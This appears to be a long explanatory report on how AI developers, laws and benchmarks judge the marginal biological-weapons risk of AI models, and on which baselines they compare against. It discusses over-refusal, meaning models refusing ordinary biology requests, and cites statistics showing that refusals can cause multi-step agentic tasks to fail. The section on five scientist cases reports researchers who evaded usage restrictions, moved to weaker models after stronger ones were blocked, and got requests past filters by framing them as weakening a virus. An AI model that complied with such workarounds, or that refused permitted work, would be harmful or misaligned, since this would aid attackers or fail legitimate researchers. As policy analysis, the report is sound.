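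Such a programme might still gain from a model that took over routine analysis or supplied expertise it had failed to recruit. A state with money but few trained people is closer to a well-funded private group. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought the main threat from AI was that it lowers the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. About 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. These results are expert opinion and don't measure how much a model helps anyone.

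### Two thresholds for two kinds of user

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so even this threshold is not about the general public. The participants in Active Site's trial were mostly undergraduates, and many came close to this description.

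The threshold for novel weapons covers harm comparable to that of Covid-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. With the model, this team could do everything that would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists in a world with no AI models better than those of 2023.

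Under an earlier version of the policy, a model only had to be able to "significantly help" such teams. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this requirement, read literally, because they made people more productive in general. The current version requires the model to replace an expert, which is much harder. It also covers less severe harm, since the earlier version required damage far beyond that of Covid-19.

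Public information is a weaker baseline for a novel weapon because nobody has published an account of a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Relevant findings may be scattered across the literature of several fields, but the team would still have to judge which ideas could work together, and very few people can. The model should therefore be compared with a specialist the team could hire instead, not with a search engine.

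How much a model adds then depends on whom the team could have hired. A rich group that no qualified person would work for could gain a great deal from a model that can stand in for an expert, while a state that already employs several experts would gain little. The policy's table of thresholds mentions users backed by leading states only at a further level, for models that could automate the work of large teams of top researchers.

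Anthropic found it hard to be confident that Mythos Preview had reached the threshold for known weapons, but applied the matching safeguards anyway. By September, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the known-weapons threshold but not the one for novel weapons, the latter "with some uncertainty". Anthropic had also placed the earlier Mythos 5 below the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model below the threshold can still add risk. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* proposes keeping both thresholds and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles a model removes.

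### Testing for expertise that nobody has published

A model's help with novel weapons is hard to test because there is no published answer to compare it with. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in what it called a catastrophic biology scenario trial. Ten biologists with doctorates, none of them an expert in biological weapons or defence, had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan involving a catastrophic biological agent. They could use the model and search the web. Several outside experts then graded each plan independently.

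Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if graders thought the model had substantially improved it and someone could credibly carry it out, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models. No plan qualified. Even the best had technical gaps, and the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The graders found the results much like those for previous models.

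Anthropic describes no internet-only group for this trial, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed. Ten people is also a small sample for detecting a rare ability. If one in 20 such biologists could produce a dangerous plan with the model's help, a group of ten would include nobody with that ability about 60% of the time.

The same model did help biologists in the virology trial, where the procedure was difficult but already published. The two results are not directly comparable, because Anthropic compared the virology procedures with those of an internet-only group but compared the catastrophic plans mainly with results from earlier models. Still, both results fit the specialists' description of the model as good at combining published findings and poor at deciding which new ideas are worth pursuing.

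The models do have some scarce skills, however. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had a biological design task based on unpublished data, which 57 leading people in the field had attempted since 2018. On average, Mythos Preview performed as well as the top quarter of them, though not as well as the best. Anthropic treats the task as an early indicator, because designing a sequence is only one part of developing a weapon.

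Outside reviewers of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model had probably not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but they thought this judgement rested on too few people. Some of the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that a design task like Dyno's underestimated the model's ability, because people had two to three hours while the model had a budget of about $50. They estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources.

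The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had let outsiders assess a similar version for other dangers. They wanted someone independent to see the unpublished evidence and ask follow-up questions. The reviewers had only Anthropic's published account, so their agreement shows that the company's reasoning is plausible but can't confirm the results behind it.

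In November, Anthropic again placed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold for novel weapons. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the system card, no report in this series of exercises has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The highest-rated report overall came from a team of specialists in the subject. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what score would have changed it, and doubts that the method would reveal a dangerous jump in ability soon enough.

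### Whether help for experts matters more

Some people who study AI and biosecurity think that trials with novices measure the wrong thing. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model sooner than novices do. By the time a model enables novices to finish difficult laboratory work, experts may have been using the same abilities for a long time, so a company that waited for a novice trial to show an effect would get its warning late.

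History also suggests that trained people can be dangerous. Aum's lead scientist is one example, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters. The biodefence researcher would have needed much less help from a model than Aum's scientist would have.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber trained scientists. Suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of them with doctorates in biology, and one person in a million in each group would cause mass deaths if they could. We would then expect about 300 such people without a doctorate and 0.2 with one, a ratio of about 1,500 to 1.

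Numbers alone don't settle the matter, because the marginal risk also depends on how much the model changes each person's chance of success. Suppose it raises that chance from practically zero to 1 in 100,000 for people without a doctorate, and from 10% to 12% for biologists. If all of them tried once, the model would add 0.003 expected successes in the larger group and 0.004 in the smaller one, so the two groups would matter about equally. If a later model raised the chance to 1 in 10,000 for people without a doctorate, they would add 0.03, over seven times as much as the biologists. (All these figures are invented.)

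Experts may account for most of the added risk at first and novices later. An expert's attack might also do more harm, which would raise experts' share of the risk. Many people fall between the two groups, such as graduates in biology or chemistry who are good at using AI. The threshold for known weapons is designed around this middle group.

Measuring how much a model helps experts is harder than measuring how much it helps novices, because experts' baselines vary more. Someone three years past a doctorate and a professor with 20 years in virology are both experts, but they would get very different results from public sources alone. One solution is to have each expert work both with and without a model, as Zhang and colleagues did with some of their novices, and to have half the experts use the model first. But the two tasks must be equally hard, and people who use the model first may learn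 something from it that helps them with the second task. Another is to randomly assign more experts, perhaps 100, to two groups.

### Five cases involving working scientists

In its September report, Anthropic described five cases in which it had stopped scientists from using its models for research with possible weapons uses. Three cases concerned viruses and two toxins. The scientists had evaded Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use Claude, and Anthropic banned the accounts it identified. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. None of them had used a Mythos or Fable model.

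The amount of help varied considerably. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker Claude models over several weeks, after safeguards had blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic estimated that the weaker models gave limited, mostly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Anthropic's filters allowed the request because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. The filters also let through most of the work on toxins, because it had plausible medical uses and the filters were meant to keep novices from learning about known weapons.

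Anthropic could not determine the scientists' intentions from what they wrote. One warning sign was that a project by apparently civilian researchers was to take place at a military institute. Another researcher told Claude to keep progress reports vague about what the team was studying. That could conceal a weapons programme, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to keep unpublished work confidential. Even an honest answer from the researcher might not settle the question. Most of Biopreparat's staff thought they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's purpose.

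It is just as hard to determine what would have happened without the model. Scientists at an infectious disease laboratory presumably write grant applications anyway, so the model's contribution to the one written in an hour may be smaller than it looks. If they already had the hypothesis, the model may have saved them a few weeks of writing, but if the model supplied it, the study might not otherwise have existed. A transcript can show who first typed an idea, but not whether the scientist would have thought of it soon afterwards without the model.

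One case comes closer to showing what happens when a model refuses. Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application, yet the research seems to have continued, and Claude later helped edit documents about it. This suggests that the project did not depend on the blocked help. But the scientists' platform also gave them access to a competitor's model, so the case doesn't show what they would have done without AI.

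A better estimate would require knowing how long the same laboratory used to spend on similar work, or having comparable scientists do the task without a model. An AI company rarely has either. It also can't tell from five selected cases how common such help is. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concluded that scientists linked to such states were using its models for significant dual-use research, not that Claude was about to enable an attack.

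Anthropic now wants access to the most advanced biological help to depend partly on who is asking. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. Checking an applicant's employer and qualifications can keep out most novices. These checks are less useful against a state programme, which can give its scientists a real laboratory and a respectable research topic without telling them what the work is for.

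## Which year and which tools count as the baseline

Anyone who estimates a model's marginal risk has to decide which tools people would still have without it. When Anthropic's filters blocked one group of scientists, the platform they were using also gave them access to a competitor's model. Anthropic's model may have added almost nothing to what they could do if the baseline includes the competitor's model, but a good deal if the baseline is only papers, databases and a search engine. A company that wants its model to look harmless therefore has a reason to include as many tools as possible.

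### Four possible baselines

The table compares one new model with four baselines, using invented numbers. With the new model, 30% of novices complete a practice task.

| Baseline | Success at the baseline | Uplift from the new model | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet before capable chatbots | 10% | 3-fold | How much more can people do now than they could then? |
| Today's internet with AI removed | 12% | 2.5-fold | How much does AI add to today's other sources? |
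| Today's internet as it is, with AI summaries and free chatbots | 20% | 1.5-fold | How much would this model add for an ordinary internet user? |
| The best rival or open-weight model | 28% | 1.07-fold | How much would this model add for someone who already uses the best alternative? |

All four uplifts are correct. A government deciding whether AI needs special rules would want to know what AI as a whole adds, so it should remove AI from the baseline. A company deciding whether to release one more model can't remove its competitors' products, so it also needs to know what its model adds to them.

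Comparing a model with the best alternative assumes that an attacker could get the same help from that alternative. A rival model that reliably refuses dangerous requests gives an attacker little, however much information it could otherwise provide. But anyone who has an open-weight model's files can train it further and may be able to remove its refusals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, gives such retraining as an example of what testers should try if the company plans to release a model's weights.

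### A control group that few people resemble

Researchers who want to compare AI with other current sources have to create an AI-free baseline artificially. Zhang and colleagues had participants hide the AI summaries in search results, and Active Site blocked AI tools on its laptops. Outside a trial, few people search the internet with AI hidden or blocked. The comparison is still a good way to estimate what AI as a whole adds, but it will usually overstate what one more model would add for someone who already reads AI summaries.

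Participants who are blocked from using AI still differ from novices in 2021. They can read papers and watch videos posted since then, and some web pages now contain text written by chatbots. Those who are used to chatbots may also be out of practice at searching, which would lower their scores. Any figure for what novices could do in 2021 must therefore be an estimate.

A trial could give one group no AI, a second group the best existing model, and a third group the new model. The results would show both what existing models add and what the new one adds beyond them. But the difference between two good models may be small, so detecting it could require far more participants.

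### 2021, 2023 and "net new"

OpenAI's framework compares the help a model gives novices with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT's release. A model needs strong safeguards before release if, by this comparison, it gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Unlimited access is a high baseline, since real novices rarely have every source and tool they might want.

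Because the baseline year is fixed, competitors' progress does not change this threshold. A model that is no better than other models on the market in 2026 still crosses it if it helps novices enough compared with the tools of 2021.

OpenAI also gives 2021 as an example baseline year in its criteria for which dangers to track. It tracks a danger only if AI could plausibly cause it, the relevant abilities are measurable, and the harm would be severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is net new if nobody could cause it in the way described with existing tools but no leading AI model. OpenAI says Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* partly inspired these criteria.

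The description of the harm includes its scale, its cost and who causes it. A state could already make some biological weapons in 2021, but a novice making one of them would still be a new harm. Showing that somebody could already do it therefore doesn't rule out a net new harm.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document on how the company complies with Californian and European AI law, repeats the 2021 baseline for novices. But for its lowest level of risk, it compares the model with "publicly available information or search engines" and gives no year. If that means today's search engines, the baseline rises as their AI answers improve. The examples for this level also include a model that troubleshoots common failures without being asked, which is more than a search engine could do in 2021.

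Anthropic gives 2023 as its reference year, but only as an example in a footnote to the threshold for novel weapons. It gives no year in the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic still listed this version of its policy as current on 2 December 2026.

GPT-4 is part of a 2023 baseline but not a 2021 one. The choice between them probably matters little in practice, because the OpenAI and RAND trials found no significant uplift from 2023 models. However, neither trial tested anything close to replacing a world-leading specialist.

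For AI research, OpenAI uses a 2024 baseline. It asks whether a model helps its researchers as much as a very capable engineer assisting each of them would have that year. Anthropic compares the pace of AI progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly to the research. The dates differ, but both companies try to choose a period before AI had much of the effect they want to measure.

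### How small steps add up

A baseline that includes the latest models moves every time a company releases a better one. Suppose that a rule allows any release that raises people's chance of success by less than 1.5-fold. Five models then come out in turn, and each raises the success rate 1.3-fold over the one before. (The numbers are invented.)

| Tools available | Successes per 1,000 people | Compared with the previous row | Compared with no AI |
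|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 100 | – | 1.0-fold |
| Model 1 | 130 | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Model 2 | 169 | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Model 3 | 220 | 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Model 4 | 286 | 1.3-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Model 5 | 371 | 1.3-fold | 3.7-fold |

Each release passes when compared with the previous one, but together they raise the success rate about 3.7-fold. Model 2 would already have exceeded the limit if it had been compared with the internet alone. The number of extra successes also grows with each release, from 30 for Model 1 to 85 for Model 5. A company could get round the rule by splitting a large improvement into two releases.

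Small steps are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 13%, a trial would need about 1,800 people per group. Detecting the whole rise from 10% to 37% would take only about 40 per group. A company that used a small trial to compare each release with the previous one could therefore find "no significant difference" five times in a row.

The meaning of a published ratio depends on its baseline. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 risk assessment, Mowshowitz isn't very worried by an estimated 1.42-fold uplift from 2025 models. He would worry about something more like tenfold, or about people doing things they otherwise couldn't do at all. The 1.42 seems to come from Active Site's trial, whose control group had no AI, so it includes all the progress models had made by mid-2025. If each new model instead brought a 1.42-fold gain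 over the last, four of them would raise success about fourfold.

A fixed baseline has a different weakness. It can show that models at a given level of capability need safeguards, but not how much difference withholding one of them would make. If Model 6 is no more helpful than Model 5, its uplift over the internet alone is still 3.7-fold, which exceeds the limit, but blocking it would prevent nothing while Model 5 remains available.

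OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. It compares a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether novices could get dangerous help from it. When it judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning competitors' models that have crossed the same threshold and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. Competitors' conduct can therefore affect how much protection OpenAI thinks a model needs, but not whether the model crosses the threshold.

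### The case for counting rivals' models

If a competitor already offers equally good help without safeguards, an attacker refused by one company can go to the competitor. The refusals then prevent few attacks, while students and scientists still lose useful answers. Anthropic argues more broadly in its policy that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong.

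Open-weight models make the argument stronger because nobody can withdraw them, so every later developer can include the help available from them in the baseline. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing a model's weights is a significant change that may require a new assessment, even if the company has already assessed the model.

Even so, an open-weight model counts toward the baseline only from the day it is released. Suppose that a company's model would add 0.02 expected attacks a year without safeguards, and that an equally capable open-weight model will follow nine months later (both numbers are invented). The company's safeguards can then prevent at most 0.015 expected attacks, because after nine months attackers can use the open-weight model instead. The delay may bring a larger benefit if governments use it to improve disease surveillance or stockpile vaccines.

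### The case against

The main objection is that every company can cite the others' models. If three companies offer equally helpful models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, even if withdrawing all three, or protecting them well, would sharply reduce the risk.

A government can regulate all three companies at once, so it should not treat their models as fixed. Even for a single company, the argument depends on how certain it is what the others will do. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may not be unavoidable, because other companies could still change their products.

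Those companies may also change their products in response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that good safety practices spread. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the employers they turned down, and says that after a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence. However, Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that some companies later added filters similar to Anthropic's for biological weapons.

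Influence can also make matters worse. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report acknowledges several ways this happens. Other developers use Claude in their work, Anthropic's research ideas spread, and its success attracts investment. Some developers also train their own models on large numbers of Claude's answers without permission, which is known as a distillation attack. These models may have Claude's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

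If a competitor built a model this way, Anthropic could not fairly count it as an independent part of the baseline when assessing the release that made the copy possible, because without that release the competitor's model might have been weaker or come out later. The copy belongs in the baseline for a later release, because by then it will exist whether or not Anthropic goes ahead.

### OpenAI's conditions for relaxing safeguards

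OpenAI's framework says what the company may do if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of danger, but only on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
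- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and it does prevent one kind, in which companies keep undercutting each other. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, and Company A scored 8 and Company B scored 3, OpenAI's rule would let Company A relax its safeguards to 4 but not to 2. Company B could not then cite that change to relax its own safeguards, because they would still be the weaker of the two.

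But this limit depends on the least careful company. If Company B had no safeguards, almost any safeguards at OpenAI would be more protective, so the condition about overall risk would be the main protection. That condition is easiest to meet when the risk is already high, because an attacker who already has one unprotected model gains little from another. OpenAI could also make a series of small adjustments that each pass, as the five models did, unless it compared each one with its original safeguards.

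A company also can't easily check a competitor's safeguards from outside. It can test whether a public model refuses dangerous questions, but not how well the competitor monitors conversations or how quickly it bans people.

### Anthropic's move from absolute to shared risk

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. In the version of its policy that took effect that month, it argued that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

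Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Neither quick biology tests nor a large laboratory trial it had supported could settle how dangerous its models were, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might not have been able to put the old policy's strictest safeguards in place alone. For example, RAND had judged that the highest of its security levels for protecting model weights was not currently possible.

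The change matters less for known biological weapons than for novel ones. For known weapons, Anthropic says it will keep or improve its existing protections whatever its competitors do. For novel weapons, it plans to apply protections at least that strong to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry go further by securing its models even against attackers with ample money and staff, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

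The policy also restricts how Anthropic may use arguments about marginal risk. In its regular risk reports, the company must estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if Anthropic's share of the industry's total is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

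The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must approve the report. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, must approve it too. These rules make it harder for the company to use the argument quietly, but they don't limit the absolute risk it could justify this way.

Anthropic has also made two promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary. Both promises apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so a model dangerous only in biology would not trigger them.

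Neither promise covers the case where a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the argument from marginal risk is most tempting. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but it doesn't commit to one.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. According to Mowshowitz, it assesses both the absolute risk from the company's models and the marginal risk given that other companies' models exist. Anthropic rated the risk from biological weapons as low but not negligible, and concluded that the benefits of continuing to develop AI outweighed the downsides. Mowshowitz sees arguments on both sides but points out that the company can't be objective about this.

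Anthropic broke the absolute risk from novel weapons into steps. Mowshowitz reports that it put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Mowshowitz quotes overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

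Mowshowitz finds several of these figures too low. He also suggests that the chance of success may depend on how much AI helps. If it does, even an estimate of absolute risk needs to state which AI models the groups could use. An estimate based on the models available in July 2026 could soon be out of date, and it doesn't show how much of the risk would exist without those models.

The report also showed how hard it is to compare companies' safeguards. Anthropic first released models with its stricter biological filters in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover some conversations with contractors until April 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the gap affected roughly 50,000 people giving feedback on the models, because the system had marked their conversations as internal use. Anthropic also changed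 its February rating of biological risk from "very low" to "low".

A competitor that relied on public evidence during those 11 months would have overestimated Anthropic's safeguards. The contractors were probably not trying to build weapons, so the gap may have added little risk. But a company could make the same mistake when it judges its own safeguards stronger than a rival's, and then relax them too far.

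Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security measures could keep up. If competitors release equally capable models with weaker safeguards during the pause, it will do little to limit the help available to an attacker, as Anthropic's argument about shared risk would suggest. If competitors also pause or strengthen their safeguards, that would be some evidence for Amodei's view that one company's restraint can change what others do.

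## Exceptions for public information in law and in model refusals

AI companies mostly choose their own baselines, but California has written one into law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to explain how they manage catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from some public information.

### California's exception

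The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. For pathogens, the incident must involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon.

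The definition excludes risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is any AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, a category that includes today's chatbots.

SB 53 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their assessment of each new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not ban any model or require any refusal, so the exception mainly affects which dangers a company has to assess and disclose. A company that read the exception broadly could leave a danger out of its assessments, and the law's ban on misleading statements would not apply if the company had acted reasonably and in good faith.

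### What the wording leaves open

SB 53 does not define "publicly accessible". A paper behind an expensive subscription, a thesis in a single university library and a leaked file are all accessible to somebody. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar exception, but only for information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. SB 53 doesn't mention an ordinary person, so a company could argue that a paper only specialists would find counts as publicly accessible.

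The word "form" suggests that the way facts are presented matters, as well as the facts themselves. A page of clear instructions and hints scattered through a dozen articles may contain the same facts in very different forms. But the law does not specify how similar two forms must be, or whether a translation or a simpler explanation changes the form.

The last part of the phrase excludes foundation models from the baseline. A company can't excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's chatbot or an open-weight model, because those are usually foundation models too. The comparison is with other sources as they are today, rather than in a fixed year, which becomes harder to apply as chatbots write more of the web. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a blog, a company could call the blog the source, and a regulator could reply that the source is the chatbot. A specialised scientific model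 trained on one kind of data may not be a foundation model, in which case its output might count as public information from another source.

Three kinds of answer show where disputes are likely. The easiest to judge is a quotation. If a model repeats a paragraph from a free online textbook, the exception applies, even if the user would never have found the textbook on their own.

The exception is harder to apply to a summary of forty papers. A company would stress that every fact was public, while a regulator would stress that nobody had published them together. The regulator might add that the law refers to "a source", not several, but this argument is weak because California's codes generally treat the singular as including the plural. The company has the better case if a published review already covers the same material. Otherwise, the text of the law does not settle whether the exception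 applies.

The exception for public information fits worst when a model gives a tailored answer to a follow-up question. Suppose a user describes a failed experiment and the model works out what went wrong. Public sources may contain the general principle but not the diagnosis. The company could still argue that the principle is the information and that applying it was trivial. That argument would be more convincing for a simple mistake than for one that had puzzled experts.

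The exception depends on where information can be found, not on how much risk the model adds. It covers a quotation from an obscure paper, even though giving that quotation to someone who could never have found the paper may add a great deal of risk. If a model gives a tailored answer to an expert who would have solved the problem an hour later, it adds almost no risk, but the exception may not apply. The company would then have to argue that the model did not "materially contribute" to the harm.

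### How the exception got into the law

According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary by the blogger tlevin, the exception was one of the bill's new amendments. The amended version is dated 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the exception among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee gave no separate reason for the exception.

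The committee did explain the definition of catastrophic risk as a whole. After his 2024 veto, Newsom had appointed a group of experts, who recommended focusing on marginal risk compared with older technologies such as search engines. The committee argued that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could also synthesise that information and guide the user.

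California courts sometimes consult committee analyses when a law is ambiguous, and this passage supports a narrow reading of the exception. If models are more dangerous than search engines because they synthesize information and guide users, legislators probably didn't mean to exempt that help whenever the underlying facts were public. The committee also paraphrased the exception as covering information in "substantially the same form", which is stricter than the law's "substantially similar form". However, its main evidence about biological weapons was the 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, which had no group that used only the internet.

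### New York, the European Union and NIST

New York's legislature passed its own law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version had no exception for public information. It covered harm that a developer's model caused or "materially enabled". If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's conduct had to be a substantial factor in it. A company could still have used the information's public availability as evidence that its model was not a substantial factor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. Adopting California's definition in full would also add the exception.

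The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess the risk that their models will enable biological attacks, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. The code has no exception for public information. Whether a model lowers a barrier depends on how high the barrier was before, so this is a marginal-risk test, but the code does not specify which year or tools to compare the model against.

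The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted voluntary guidance on the misuse of powerful models. The second draft, from January 2025, puts more emphasis on marginal risk than the first and recommends that developers consider what a model adds to existing tools. Whether information is already public is therefore part of the comparison, but does not by itself create an exemption.

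| Law or guidance | Exception for public information | Marginal-risk test |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Partly, through "materially contribute" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | No | Partly, through "substantial factor" |
| EU code of practice | No | Yes, with no fixed baseline |
| NIST's second draft | No | Yes, compared with existing tools |

### Can public facts add up to a secret?

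An American court faced a similar dispute in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. The government sued to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even if a private citizen works it out independently.

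The magazine argued that Morland had relied on public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents, and that the government could not make public facts secret again. It also argued that the First Amendment almost never allows the government to block a publication in advance. The government replied that some of the article's content was not public. It also argued that selecting and combining the right facts could endanger national security even if every fact was public.

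Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication in March 1979. He found that the article contained important concepts that were not public. He thought it might help a medium-sized country develop the bomb faster by steering it away from dead ends, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide. His reasoning is close to a marginal-risk test, because it compares how quickly a country could progress with and without the article. The defence later showed that the government had declassified relevant reports by mistake and left them where the public could read them, but Warren still refused to lift the order.

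No appeal court ruled on the arguments. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter containing similar information that September, and the magazine printed the article. The case is a weak precedent because it produced only a preliminary decision by one trial judge. Warren also never had to decide whether a combination of purely public facts is enough, because he found that some of the concepts were not public. SB 53 makes companies disclose risks and doesn't stop anyone from publishing, so the very high standard for blocking publication in advance would not apply. But a regulator who wanted to keep a model's summary of forty papers outside the exception would make much the same argument the government made in 1979.

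### What a refusal costs and what it protects

Companies face the same question whenever a model might refuse a request. If the answer is already public, a refusal seems to waste a researcher's time without stopping an attacker, who can look it up.

However, the burden on researchers and the protection against attackers both depend on what the model would have added. If the answer takes a minute to find elsewhere, a refusal delays either person by only a minute. If the model would have saved a week of reading, a refusal delays the researcher by a week, but it also denies that help to an attacker, who might then give up. Public availability alone therefore doesn't establish that a refusal both burdens researchers and fails to hinder attackers.

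Researchers, students and patients vastly outnumber attackers, so refusals that harm each of them only slightly can do a lot of harm in total. A refusal can also lose the user much more than one answer. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, point out that when a model works through a long task on its own, a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail. If a harmless task has 20 steps and the model has an independent 2% chance of refusing each one, it will fail to finish about a third of the time.

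### How the benchmarks sort requests

In 2026, several research groups published benchmarks that measure both over-refusal, when a model refuses an ordinary biology request, and under-refusal, when it answers a high-risk one. The benchmarks differ in how they separate ordinary requests from high-risk ones.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, sort 542 questions in *BioTIER* (2026) by how much harm the answers could do and how much science needs them. They think models should refuse the most dangerous set for nearly everyone and answer a second set, about research with serious potential for misuse, only for verified scientists. The third set, which they think models should answer for anyone, includes ordinary biology and general or commonly known information about risky subjects. They therefore treat a question as safer when the answer is common knowledge, but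 not merely because it has been published somewhere.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 groups of three protein-design requests. The task is the same within each group, but the protein comes from a human, a pathogen of moderate concern, or a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. This makes it easier to tell whether a model is reacting to the biological risk or to the type of task.

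Wintermute and colleagues adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 others that contain a hidden hazard. A model that refuses a routine task applies a stricter standard than the journals that published such work, but the researchers do not claim that an ideal model would never refuse one. Some of the research is dual-use, and companies may reasonably set different limits.

### What they found

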